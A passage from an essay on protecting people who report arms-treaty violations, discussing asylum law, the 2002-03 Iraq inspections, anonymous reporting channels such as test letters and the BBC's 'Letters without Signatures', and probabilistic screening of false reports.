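But the Court was interpreting particular treaties, and states can write different ones. In 1954 Latin American states signed a convention at Caracas that reversed the first two rulings. Under the convention, the state that grants asylum decides what kind of offence it is, and the local government must provide a safe-conduct immediately when asked, except in cases of force majeure. Fourteen states have ratified it. Haya de la Torre left the embassy in April 1954, after more than five years.

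An arms treaty could copy both rules and give the inspectorate the embassy's role. This would settle the law, but police might still break it. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice-president to whom Mexico had just granted asylum, even though both countries belong to the Caracas convention.

### Getting the family out

Portnoy doubted that rewards could be delivered to a reporter in a hostile country, and he had the same doubt about the reporter's right to travel. He was thinking of the Soviet Union, which let few of its citizens emigrate, but the objection applies to any government that controls passports and airports.

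The family could try to leave quietly before she reports. Traveling together may attract attention, but traveling separately gives the border police four chances to stop somebody. If each of them independently has a 90 percent chance of getting through, the chance that all four get out is only 66 percent, and a government that catches one child can use that child to make both parents return.

States came closest to overruling a government on this point in Iraq. On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. It allowed inspectors to interview anyone they wished in private, inside or outside Iraq, and said they "may facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members outside of Iraq", according to the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*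 (2002). Iraq also had to name everyone who had worked on its banned weapons programmes. The resolution was binding and backed by the threat of war. However, the inspectors chose whom to interview, so it was not designed for people who volunteered information, and it did not mention asylum.

The two bodies with this power were the IAEA, then under Mohamed ElBaradei, and UNMOVIC, which dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The American government pressed them to use it. Nadis, in *Spiriting away scientists*, reports that Washington asked UNMOVIC to seek defections aggressively, and that some officials favoured removing experts by force. Blix replied that his team would not abduct anybody and was not "serving as a defection agency".

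He did not oppose interviews abroad in principle. *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, a chapter from Britain's official inquiry into the war, records what he told a press conference that November. He said that defectors had been a very important source, and that Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated quite a number of the people earlier inspectors had interviewed. But although he had the Security Council's backing, he doubted, as Portnoy did, that taking people abroad was practical if Iraq would not allow it.

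Nobody had worked out the practical details of questioning Iraqi scientists abroad either. On 13 December ElBaradei said that the IAEA would not hesitate to use its authority if there was a need, according to Dawn's *Inspectors may quiz scientists from Iraq* (2002). By 23 December he was saying that it had still not settled how to question people abroad and had to consider their safety and perhaps asylum, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Iraqi scientists questioned* (2002). TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* adds that Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to give the scientists or their families asylum. Scientists who wanted to stay abroad could therefore count only on Britain and the United States, which had offered to take them but were preparing to invade Iraq.

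In December an Iraqi official said the government would not threaten any scientist who preferred to talk abroad, according to PBS (2002). But by 10 January the government had effectively ruled out such trips, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), which cited the Washington Post.

Even in Baghdad, private interviews were hard to get. UNMOVIC asked 28 people between December and the end of February, and all refused at first. One senior scientist came to his appointment alone but declined to be interviewed on UNMOVIC's terms, according to UN News' *As Security Council hears update of Iraq arms probe*. In January Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept, and just before the next round of talks it announced that three had changed their minds. By 7 March, 10 of 38 had agreed. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives a final count of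 14 private interviews out of 54 requested.

The first acceptances came when the government wanted them, and someone who speaks in private because his government told him to is unlikely to reveal much. Blix said on 7 March that undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq and that he would request interviews abroad "shortly", according to a CNN transcript (2003). The inspectors left on 18 March and the war began the next day, so apparently nobody ever went abroad to be interviewed.

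UNMOVIC had a plane that flew between Baghdad and Larnaca in Cyprus, and it could easily have carried a scientist's family. But UNMOVIC did not have Iraq's consent, a neutral country that would let the family stay, or, probably, scientists willing to take the risk.

It is hard to know how much the inspectors missed, because the Americans found no stockpiles of banned weapons made after 1991 and many scientists may have had nothing to reveal. A scientist who flew to Cyprus and truthfully said that the weapons were gone would have endangered the relatives he left behind, and Washington would probably not have believed him, so a false story might have served him better. Blix told the Security Council that the regime "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews", according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). The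 offer of asylum could also have made the interviews less credible.

A treaty could do better by making foreign travel routine before anyone needs it. Each year, the inspectorate might draw names by lot from a list of weapons scientists and engineers and invite them abroad with their families. An engineer who wanted to report a violation could then leave as one of many invited guests, and a government that kept her children at home would have to explain why. The drawback is that she might wait years for an invitation. If the list has 5,000 names and the inspectorate invites 200 people a year, her turn comes once every 25 years on average. Inviting 1,000 a year would reduce this to five years, at considerable expense.

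### Who takes them in, and who pays

A family that escapes also needs to be able to stay abroad. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan with his brother, their wives and their children. He spoke to UN inspectors in Amman, and Iraq, worried about what he might say, handed over a large collection of hidden documents. But he became isolated in Jordan and had no good prospects. In February 1996 he accepted Saddam's offer of a pardon and went home, where gunmen killed him within days.

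The inspectorate has no territory, so it cannot give the engineer a country to live in. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has the same problem with witnesses. Its statute requires it to protect them, and its registrar, the chief administrator, negotiates agreements with member states willing to take them in. The rules allow these agreements to stay confidential and to cover other people put at risk by a witness's testimony, who can include family.

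By the early 2020s, roughly two dozen of the International Criminal Court's about 120 member states had signed agreements with it to relocate witnesses. Even these states generally decide case by case whom to accept. The court treats relocation as a last resort, partly because it uproots people from their work, language and relatives. Since 2010, the court has had a special fund through which richer members can help states with less money take witnesses.

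For the engineer, this system has two advantages over a right of asylum alone. The agreements are in place before she needs them, and the office that moves her is separate from the people who want her evidence. The ICC's judges required that separation in 2008, when they ruled that the prosecutor could not relocate witnesses on his own initiative. An inspectorate should also keep the two roles separate, because an investigator who can offer a witness a new life abroad has undue influence over the witness's testimony.

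A less encouraging case involved three Congolese prisoners who came to The Hague in 2011 to testify before the ICC. They accused their own president of involvement in crimes, then asked the Netherlands for asylum because they feared going home. They spent about three years in detention while the court and the Dutch authorities worked out what to do with them, and in 2014 the Netherlands sent them back. Their claims were much weaker than the engineer's because they were themselves suspected of serious crimes, but they had still accused a serving head of state before a court that could not grant them asylum or offer them another country.

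Paying for resettlement is a smaller problem. If the inspectorate resettled 20 families a year and supported each for three years, it would be supporting 60 families at a time. At $100,000 per family per year for housing, language lessons, security and retraining, this would cost $6 million a year, which is between 1 and 2 percent of the IAEA's regular budget. The treaty should require members to pay in proportion to their wealth, because a fund that depends on donations may be empty when a family needs it.

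In the best version of the example, the inspectorate records her evidence on Tuesday and certifies her as a reporter on Wednesday. A country that has already agreed to take such families issues four visas, and her own government provides the safe-conduct that the treaty requires. If her government refuses, the family stays in the office while other governments apply pressure, and the refusal is at least a publicly visible violation of the treaty.

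### If the report is wrong

Inspectors visit the plant and find that the engineer was mistaken. The secret parts were for a weather rocket. Should the family have to go home?

Refugee law sensibly considers the danger a reporter faces, not whether her report was correct. Her government may be angrier about a false accusation than a true one. If she would face persecution, a country bound by the Refugee Convention may not normally send her back, and an arms treaty should not change this. The inspectorate could still withhold any reward for a false report.

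Deliberate lies are harder to deal with, because a new life abroad is a large reward. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built biological weapons laboratories on trucks. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the claim to the Security Council in February 2003, and UNMOVIC carried out several inspections to check intelligence about such vehicles. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. He said he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, but his story had also made him valuable to Germany while it was deciding whether he could stay.

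Rotblat wanted a penalty for deliberate falsehoods. If the engineer lied, a fine or prison in the country that took her in would be compatible with refugee law, but deporting her to a country where she would be persecuted generally would not be. Her family raises a further difficulty, because her children did not lie and may have been at school in their new country for years by the time anyone finds out.

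### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu could have claimed asylum in Britain. He left his job at the Dimona nuclear centre in 1985, travelled abroad with photographs he had secretly taken there, and by September 1986 was in London, telling his story to *The Sunday Times*. He was outside Israel, in a country that had joined the Refugee Convention, and he had good reason to fear going back. Britain would have had to consider his claim, though he would still have had to show that he faced persecution rather than prosecution.

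Before he got that far, a woman working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. He was already in custody when the newspaper published his account on 5 October. A closed court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Melman's automatic protection would have given him guards and a safe place to stay during his weeks in London, when only the newspaper was looking after him.

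After his release in 2004, Israel forbade him to leave the country or to speak to foreigners without permission. He asked Norway for asylum, but it refused on the ground that he had applied from outside Norway. Documents made public in 2008 indicated that the immigration directorate had been ready to accept him but that ministers had overruled it, partly out of concern for relations with Israel. He also tried other countries, including Sweden and Ireland, without success. The requirement to apply from inside a country is particularly harsh on someone whose government will not let him travel there.

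In 2015 he married a Norwegian academic, and two years later Norway gave him permission to live there with her, but Israel still would not let him leave.

### Asylum in a rival state

The governments most eager to accept a reporter are often her own government's enemies. Accepting their offer can ruin her reputation even if everything she reported was true.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of documents about its surveillance programmes in 2013. There was no inspectorate he could have gone to instead. He was in Hong Kong when the United States charged him under the Espionage Act and revoked his passport. He flew to Moscow on 23 June, by his own account intending to go on to Latin America, and spent nearly six weeks in the airport. He asked about twenty countries for asylum. Several in Europe, including Austria, Finland and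 Norway, replied that he had to be on their soil to apply. On 2 July a plane carrying the Bolivian president home from Moscow had to land in Vienna after European governments closed their airspace to it, apparently because they suspected that Snowden was on board.

Russia gave Snowden temporary asylum on 1 August 2013 and citizenship in 2022, and his critics have used this against him ever since. In 2016 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives reported that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since his arrival. Snowden denies having cooperated with them and says he took no documents to Russia. Outsiders cannot settle the question, and this uncertainty causes much of the damage to his reputation, because a person who depends on a government for his safety cannot easily show that he is independent of it.

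Edward Snowden's reputation suffered more than his evidence did. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of telephone records, which he had revealed, went beyond what Congress had authorised. The judges did not have to trust him, because the government had acknowledged the programme. Inspectors likewise do not have to trust an engineer who brings drawings and serial numbers, because they can visit the plant. An engineer who can offer only her memory of a conversation needs to be believed, so she has much more to lose by moving to a rival country.

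The inspectorate can limit the harm by taking the reporter's statement and copying her documents before any government offers to take her in, so that nobody can say a rival government wrote them. It should also exclude her country's main adversaries from the states that might receive her, unless she asks for them or no other state will accept her. Small neutral countries are therefore especially important, though in 2003 Cyprus was willing to provide a room for the interview but not to let the family stay.

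## A safe channel and a way to sift false reports

Before any country can take the engineer in, her report has to reach the inspectorate, and she will probably have to send it while she is still at home. A channel that works for her has to meet five requirements:

- She has to know that it exists. Rotblat wanted frequent advertisements on television and in newspapers, with details of how to get in touch.
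- She has to be able to use it without permission from her employer or her government.
- It has to hide who she is.
- Her government should find it hard to block.
- If her government interferes anyway, the inspectorate has to be able to tell.

A channel that the government can block may still be useful if inspectors can see when it is blocked, because they then know where to start asking questions.

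### Five designs

Melman's proposal to use the ordinary post is the simplest. Portnoy described four others and thought all of them intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary.

Bohn suggested telephone offices throughout the participating countries, so that the inspectorate could receive anonymous calls despite wiretapping. Presumably a policeman listening in would hear the report but not know who was speaking. That was a reasonable hope in 1961, when the engineer could have used a public telephone. Telephone companies now record the number each call came from and the rough location of any mobile phone used.

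At Szilard's walk-in offices, a person reporting a violation could hand over drawings and answer questions on the spot, but anyone watching the door could see her.

An earlier writer on Soviet research wanted the inspectorate to question prominent scientists and engineers regularly. Such interviews would not single the engineer out, but they would reach only prominent people, whom the government running a secret programme probably trusts most. RAND's plan to look for knowledge of violations at various levels is better in this respect, since a machinist may be less committed to the programme than its director.

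Galtung asked his fellow scientists to design a transistor radio that could send as well as receive, tuned to the inspectorate's wavelength, to be given free to every household. Owning one would not be suspicious if everybody had one, but transmitting would be riskier because police can locate a transmitter with direction-finding equipment, as the Germans did with Allied agents in occupied Europe.

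| Design | Needs no permission | Hides the sender | How a state could block it | Would the inspectorate notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Yes | Fairly well | Stop selected letters | Often, with test letters |
| Telephone offices | Yes | Poorly today | Cut the lines | Yes, with test calls |
| Walk-in offices | Yes | No | Put police at the door | Yes |
| Regular interviews | No, the inspectorate has to pick her | Among her colleagues | Withhold people or coach them | Refusals yes, coaching often not |
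| Household radio | Yes | Poorly | Jam the wavelength | Yes |

Portnoy preferred the post because it already exists and is easy to test. He also thought the channel only had to run one way, from the people to the inspectorate, which would make it easier for governments to accept. But a first letter nearly always leaves something out, such as which building the parts are in, and with a one-way channel the inspectorate cannot ask the sender for the missing details.

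### What test letters can show

Melman wanted the inspectorate to constantly mail itself letters and packages from various parts of the country, using the same published address as everybody else. If the post office cannot tell these test letters from real ones, it cannot stop real ones without stopping some tests too. If it stops one letter in a hundred at random and the inspectorate sends 300 test letters, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one goes missing.

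Portnoy would have treated tampering or non-delivery as evidence of a violation and imposed sanctions. This is too strict, because letters also get lost in countries that comply. If the post normally loses one letter in 200, an inspectorate that sends 2,000 a month should expect to lose about ten. A loss of 12 would be within normal variation, but a loss of 50 would be a strong sign of interference.

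A competent government will target particular letters rather than choose them at random. It might stop all mail to the inspectorate from the engineer's town and none from elsewhere. If the country has 1,000 towns and the inspectorate posts one test letter in each of 300, it has a 70 percent chance of missing her town. The inspectorate could cover every town within four months by testing new ones each time, though her letter may have been stopped by then. It could also post more letters near the plants it suspects, but the pattern of tests might reveal which plants those are.

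Opening a letter and sending it on is harder to detect than stopping it. Melman suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design test envelopes that would show whether they had been opened. If the police steam open an envelope and find a blank sheet, they know it is a test and can take more care with that kind of envelope in future. A good test letter therefore has to contain a convincing false report that the inspectorate can recognise and ignore. An invented report about a real plant could lead the police to interrogate the people who work there, a danger Melman did not discuss.

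Someone also has to post the test letters without the police noticing, and the police can follow the inspectorate's staff. Portnoy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each plant test mail inside the other, but each side watched the other's diplomats too. Szilard's 1961 paper has a better answer, though he proposed it for a different purpose. Once disarmament was nearly complete, foreign governments could employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors to look for violations that others had missed. The inspectors would register with the International Control Commission and carry a badge that made them immune from arrest. Each year the Commission would name a few of them, chosen at random, so that the FBI could watch them for signs of subversion. Inspectors like these could post test letters from any street in the country.

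Test letters cannot detect a camera pointed at the postbox outside the plant. The US Postal Service photographs the outside of the mail it sorts, and law enforcement agencies can ask for the pictures. A government could use such photographs to find out who was writing to the inspectorate and still deliver every letter on time and unopened, so the tests would find nothing wrong.

### Letters to the BBC

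East Germans used a channel much like Melman's to write to a radio programme. The BBC broadcast *Letters without Signatures* to East Germany until 1974, and its presenter, Austin Harrison, read out anonymous letters from listeners. According to the BBC, he announced a new postal address every few weeks, and people wrote in their thousands. One address, Kantstrasse 45 in Berlin, was rubble left from the war. The West Berlin post office diverted everything sent there to a private box.

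The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, also listened to the programme and immediately alerted post offices to each new address. People kept writing even though, according to the German broadcaster DW, they faced threats of drastic prison sentences and postal checks throughout the country led the Stasi to some of them.

One of the writers was a schoolboy named Borchardt, who believed that nobody could trace him. His class had to write essays about themselves and their goals in life, and the school passed the essays to a Stasi agent, who compared the handwriting with letters the Stasi had intercepted. Borchardt's father had thought his handwriting so terrible that he wanted the boy's sister to copy the essay out, according to the BBC account quoted in Opinion Dominion's *Some Cold War history for a Sunday* (2017). She did not copy it, and Borchardt went to prison.

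Thousands of letters were arriving, so the programme's staff could reasonably have thought that the channel worked. Test letters might have shown them that some mail was going missing, but not that the Stasi was collecting school essays. So an inspectorate should tell people how to write safely as well as where to send their letters. Printing a letter avoids the risk of being identified by handwriting, but the letter may still be traced to the printer, because many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots that identifies the machine.

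Unlike Melman's scheme, the broadcasts let a listener know that her letter had arrived, because she heard it on the air. An inspectorate could do this more discreetly by asking people to include a long random number in their letters and then broadcasting the numbers it had received. If the engineer did not hear her number within a month, she could try another route.

### Reports without a name

A channel that protects the engineer's identity will also carry letters from people who are mistaken, malicious or working for a government. Portnoy warned that a flood of false reports could make the inspectorate less alert and slower to react. He also warned that a steady flow of ambiguous reports could cause repeated alarms, until the treaty was worth so little to its members that it collapsed. He and Rotblat pointed out that a government planning to cheat might send false reports itself, and Rotblat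 added that terrorists might do the same.

Rotblat compared false reports to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, which societies had learned to live with. To screen reports, he suggested, for example, that the inspectorate disregard anonymous ones and investigate a reporter's good faith before acting. He also said that the whole subject needed more study.

Disregarding anonymous reports would stop many hoaxes by bored or spiteful people. It would do much less to stop a government, which can find a working engineer to sign a false report and has no reason to punish her afterwards. It would also exclude people who are too frightened to give their names, who are often the ones who know something. Investigating whether a reporter acted in good faith is also dangerous if it means asking her colleagues about her.

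The inspectorate can get most of what Rotblat wanted without insisting on a name in the first letter. Several arrangements would help:

- A small intake office keeps the reporter's name, and the inspectors see only a number. This is confidentiality rather than anonymity, and it requires her to trust the office.
- She stays anonymous but can answer questions. Police in the German state of Lower Saxony have used an online mailbox of this kind for tips about corruption and economic crime since 2003. An AI agency could take reports in the same way.
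- A lawyer stands between them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, lets people who want a reward report anonymously through a lawyer, but they have to identify themselves before it pays.
- The response depends on how well the inspectorate can test the report. An anonymous letter might justify a look at satellite pictures or an extra question during a routine visit, while a public accusation would need much more.

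The second arrangement is probably the most useful to the engineer, because the inspectorate can test her knowledge without learning who she is. It also requires that the inspectorate be able to reply to her as safely as she can write to it, which is difficult by post.

### What existing bodies accept

The rules of the two main arms inspectorates give individuals very little standing. The IAEA's safeguards agreements are with states. They allow a special inspection if the agency decides it cannot do its job with the information it has, including the state's explanations. They contain no procedure for citizens to submit reports and no promise of an answer.

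The IAEA uses information from outsiders. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The agency questioned Iran about them, and Mohamed ElBaradei visited Natanz the following February. An engineer who wrote to the IAEA might get the same attention, but that would be up to the agency.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, can carry out a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in a member state. Only another member state can request one, and it has to provide the information that caused its concern. The engineer would have to persuade a foreign government to make a request based on her report, which brings her close to being a spy. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority,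 if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW has been more open to information from individuals when investigating the use of chemical weapons. Its fact-finding mission in Syria, which began in 2014, interviewed witnesses and accepted material from private organisations.

The UN Committee against Torture consists of ten experts who monitor the Convention against Torture. Under Article 22 of the convention, people can complain to the committee about their own treatment if their state has accepted the procedure, but the committee must reject anonymous complaints. Under a separate procedure in Article 20, the committee can open a confidential inquiry when it receives "reliable information" that a state practises torture systematically. Article 20 does not limit who may supply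 the information or bar anonymous sources. States can opt out of this procedure when they join the convention.

The difference is justified because a complaint under Article 22 is about what a state did to a particular person, and the state can hardly answer it or make amends without knowing who she is. Under Article 20, the committee can investigate systematic torture without relying on any single victim. A report about a missile plant is more like a report of systematic torture, because the inspectors need to know where the plant is and what it makes, which they can find out without the engineer's name. The Article 20 procedure is therefore the better model for an arms inspectorate.

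### Who reads the reports first

Portnoy looked for a body that already handled large numbers of letters from individuals, and chose the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints against European governments before they could reach the European Court of Human Rights. By September 1970 the Commission had received over 4,600 applications. It declared about 4,400 of them, or 95 percent, inadmissible without asking the government concerned to comment, and rejected about 150 more after hearing from the government. Of the remaining 53, it combined 39 that raised the same issue into one. Portnoy says this left about 18 cases, but his figures give 15.

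The figures show that a small body can dispose of most complaints without involving governments, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell true reports from false ones. The commission could reject an application because the applicant had not yet tried the courts at home or had waited too long, and neither reason bears on whether the report was true. It also refused anonymous petitions. It received 4,600 applications over about 17 years, or roughly five a week, and a government determined to flood it with false reports could submit more than that in an afternoon.

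Portnoy drew a three-step procedure from the commission's work. First, the commission used its own information to decide whether to accept a complaint. Second, it put the evidence to the accused government, heard the reply, held an inquiry if necessary and tried to reach a settlement before the third step, sanctions.

Portnoy changed the first step for an arms treaty. The inspectorate would forward reports about a country to one of its adversaries, which would compare them with what its satellites and spies had found and decide whether to pursue them. Most reports would end there. If still worried, the adversary would confront the accused government, which could supply documents or, when necessary, allow an inspection. Portnoy suggested trying this on a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads for different targets, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.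 Staff borrowed from the UN would receive and sort the letters, and the American and Soviet negotiators would each study the reports about the other side.

This had a practical advantage in 1971, because the superpowers had satellites and the UN did not. But it lets the government with the strongest interest in the answer decide first. Portnoy saw that forwarding every report might expose legitimate military secrets, and that an adversary might insist on an inspection that the accused government considered an excuse for espionage. He argued that both sides would be reasonable because they would want the treaty to survive, but admitted that international politics often does not work that way. He concluded that reports should at first only supplement other kinds of inspection, until the two sides had learned to handle them together.

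Two further objections seem more serious. An adversary that wants the treaty to survive has a reason to drop a true report if exposing the violation would wreck the agreement. An adversary that wants to wreck it can write false reports, receive them back from the inspectorate and confirm them with secret intelligence that nobody else can check. The procedure also endangers the engineer, because it passes the letter she wrote to an international body on to the adversary's government, which would help a prosecutor in her own country build a case against her.

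The inspectorate could instead do the first screening itself and ask several governments for satellite pictures of an area without showing them the letter. Using a rival's intelligence would still cause trouble. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its board American satellite pictures of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board called for access to the sites. North Korea objected that the evidence came from a hostile state and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

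### How much one report proves

Suppose that 2 percent of states are cheating. Over a certain period, a cheating state gives rise to a credible report 60 percent of the time. An honest state does so only 5 percent of the time, because somebody has made a mistake or told a good lie. The chance that a state with one report against it is cheating is then:

(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 20%

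This probability is low because honest states far outnumber cheating ones. Out of 1,000 states, 20 would be cheating, and 12 of those would have a report against them. Of the 980 honest states, 49 would have one too. An inspectorate that publicly accused all 61 would be wrong four times out of five. Still, a report raises the probability of cheating tenfold, which easily justifies looking at satellite pictures. If no report arrives, the probability falls from 2 percent to just under 1 percent.

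Now suppose the inspectorate receives a second report about the same state, independent of the first and with the same probabilities. About 7 of the 12 cheating states would have a second report, but only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest ones. The chance that the state is cheating would rise to about 75 percent, and a third independent report would raise it to 97 percent.

Several reports are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If two people at the plant have heard the same rumour, their letters are not much better than one. Suppose that an honest state with one false report against it has a 30 percent chance of a second, because the rumour has spread. The second report then raises the probability of a violation only from 20 percent to 33 percent. In his speech about Iraq's mobile laboratories, Colin Powell cited three sources besides al-Janabi, whose story was invented.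 One was an Iraqi major whom American military intelligence had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier, in a warning that the people preparing the speech had missed.

By the same arithmetic, a flood of hoaxes makes genuine reports less convincing even if nobody believes any particular hoax. If hoaxes good enough to pass the screening raise the rate of false reports from 5 percent to 30 percent, a single report implies less than a 5 percent chance of cheating.

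The 60 percent figure also depends on the conspiracy being fairly large. If only six people know about a few hidden bombs, the chance of a genuine report might be 1 percent, as in the earlier example. The cheating state would also attract false reports at the usual 5 percent rate, so it would face a report about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an honest state. The inspectorate would then learn almost nothing from a report unless it could check the contents.

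A checkable detail can be worth more than a second witness. Suppose the engineer's letter gives the serial number of a machine tool in a workshop that inspectors already visit. Perhaps half of genuine reports would contain a correct detail of this kind, compared with only one in 50 false reports. If the number is right, the probability that her report is genuine rises from 20 percent in the original example to about 86 percent, without anyone needing to know her name. The detail could still give her away if only four people work near that machine, so the inspectors should record the serial number of every machine in the room.

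## Why states have refused these provisions

No arms treaty protects people who report violations. As far as the published record shows, governments hardly ever discussed the idea, so the lack of protection does not mean they considered and rejected it. Most of the reasons people give for the refusal come from scholars predicting what governments would say.

### Khrushchev's assurance

Nikita Khrushchev gave the clearest answer on record from a head of government, and it was yes. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who had paid for the first Pugwash conference, gave a lunch for him in New York on 26 September 1960. A scientist named Hill asked Khrushchev there about having the population report violations of a disarmament agreement to an international agency. According to the New York Times, which Portnoy quotes, Khrushchev solemnly accepted the idea and said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal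 at any time".

Khrushchev is slightly cooler in the official Soviet text, which spells his name Khrushchov. He welcomes what Hill said and adds that he "can undersign" it, but the words "at any time" are missing. Nobody mentions immunity or asylum in either version, so Khrushchev agreed that people could report violations, but not that anyone would protect them afterwards.

He was also in a mood to sign agreements. A few minutes earlier, when a guest asked about cooperating with Canada on ore sales, he had offered to sign one on the spot.

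His assurance depended on disarmament coming first. He told the same guests that he wanted "controlled disarmament, and not control over armaments". In a radio interview on 13 October he said he would accept any kind of international control once the United States agreed to a disarmament treaty and carried it out. Western governments wanted to settle the controls first. That autumn Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, told his American counterpart that Khrushchev had "shied away" when Prime Minister Harold Macmillan tried to discuss inspection with him, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Szilard, who discussed citizen reporting with Khrushchev on 5 October, took him more seriously.

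### Treaties without the clause

Khrushchev had a chance to show that he meant it when the Soviet Union proposed a draft treaty on general and complete disarmament in March 1962. The United States followed with an outline in April. Neither document appears to have covered citizens' reports. The American outline did call for national laws that would bind individuals and punish them for breaking the treaty, which is half of Bohn's scheme. The engineer's managers could have been prosecuted under such laws, but the laws would not have made it safe for her to report them.

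Portnoy consulted a 1968 survey that tried to cover every verification procedure states had discussed since the Second World War, and found "no hint" of inspection by the people. This is decent evidence that states never seriously negotiated over the idea. It does not show that governments considered and rejected it, or explain why the Soviet draft left out something Khrushchev had offered to sign eighteen months earlier. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention is even weaker evidence of what governments thought, because they never negotiated over it.

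A better opportunity came in 2017, when about 130 states met at the UN to negotiate the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A UN working group had already listed citizen reporting among the possible verification measures. The president of the conference was a diplomat from Costa Rica, which had twice submitted the Model Convention to the UN, so at least some of the negotiators must have known of the idea. In June, *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) urged the negotiators to add a "Rotblat clause" requiring every member state to pass laws that oblige all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protect those who do.

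The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July without the clause. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* records that the proposal "was not agreed" and gives no reason. The only proposal it cites is the one by Mian and colleagues, so the delegations may never have debated it. There are several possible explanations:

- The article came out after the first draft of the treaty and only weeks before the end of the talks.
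- Delegations already disagreed about how much verification the treaty should contain.
- 123 of the participating states already had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and may have thought these were enough.

The nine nuclear-armed states did not attend the negotiations, so they could not have blocked the clause there, and states with no nuclear weapons to hide still left it out.

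A member state can still adopt a Rotblat clause on its own. Article 5 of the TPNW requires each state to pass the laws needed to carry out the treaty, and Philippe and Mian suggest in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification* that disarming states include the clause in those laws. This could give people who report violations protection in their own country's courts, but it would not oblige any other country to take them in.

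### The 1977 conference on territorial asylum

Governments have debated asylum in much more detail, but for refugees in general rather than people who report arms violations. In 1967 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on territorial asylum. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Territorial Asylum* explains that the declaration was not binding and left states free to grant asylum on whatever grounds they saw fit. Work on a binding convention followed. The UN General Assembly's *Elaboration of a draft Convention on Territorial Asylum* (1974) passed by 105 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. A group of experts reviewed the draft in 1975, and delegations met in Geneva for nearly four weeks in January and February 1977.

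On 2 February, two days before the conference closed, they were still arguing about article 3, on non-refoulement. The experts' text gave some protection to people already inside a country. For people at the border, it asked states only to use their "best endeavours" not to turn them away. Canada had already complained about this phrase in an earlier draft, calling it undefined and ambiguous in comments that UNHCR published. The positions in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 25th Meeting* (1977) were far apart:

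- Nigeria, Australia, West Germany and the United States wanted people at the border to have the same protection as people inside. Nigeria's delegate argued that someone at the border needed it more, because the authorities were usually in pursuit.
- The Soviet Union and East Germany wanted to delete the sentence about the border altogether. The Soviet delegate also supported changing "shall" to "may" and "entitled to" to "eligible for", because he thought only states could and should decide whom to admit.
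- Turkey wanted an exception for sudden mass arrivals that endangered a country's security.
- Argentina was willing to accept the experts' text with small changes, and thought most other delegations were too.

The conference ended without a convention. A later United Nations study noted the states' tendency to safeguard their "sovereign prerogatives". This is much closer to a reasoned refusal than anything in the history of the reporting clauses, but the states were refusing a duty to strangers who might arrive in very large numbers.

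### Who decides when to be disloyal

Portnoy called political unacceptability the most persistent criticism of inspection by the people. Critics argued that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when disloyalty was required, and that the Soviet Union was especially sure to refuse. Portnoy cited two scholars for this argument, but no government. Khrushchev's answer casts some doubt on their view, even if he did not mean it. Portnoy sensibly concluded that the only accurate way to find out what governments would accept might be to propose it to them.

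The engineer's government decided what the country owes the rest of the world when it ratified the treaty, and the inspectorate decides whether there has been a violation. The engineer decides only to take a secret out of the country, without asking anybody. Governments probably mind this most, because they are more relaxed about reports that stay within the country. Since 1998, for example, American intelligence employees have had a legal route for taking urgent concerns about classified matters to the intelligence committees of Congress.

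The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has a similar limit. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public procurement and nuclear safety. But under Article 3, it does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or the rules protecting classified information. It also excludes many reports about defence procurement. So an engineer who reports a cracked pipe at a reactor is protected against dismissal, but she can't count on the directive if she uses a classified drawing to report that the reactor is making plutonium for a bomb.

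This exclusion may reflect the limits of EU law rather than a judgment about people who report secret weapons. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the drafters had little power to go further, and each state may offer wider protection in its own law. Still, the member states were friendly democracies, and their rules were for people who would mostly report to authorities at home. If they excluded national security even there, they are unlikely to offer more protection to people who report to a foreign inspectorate.

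### Secrets that remain under a treaty

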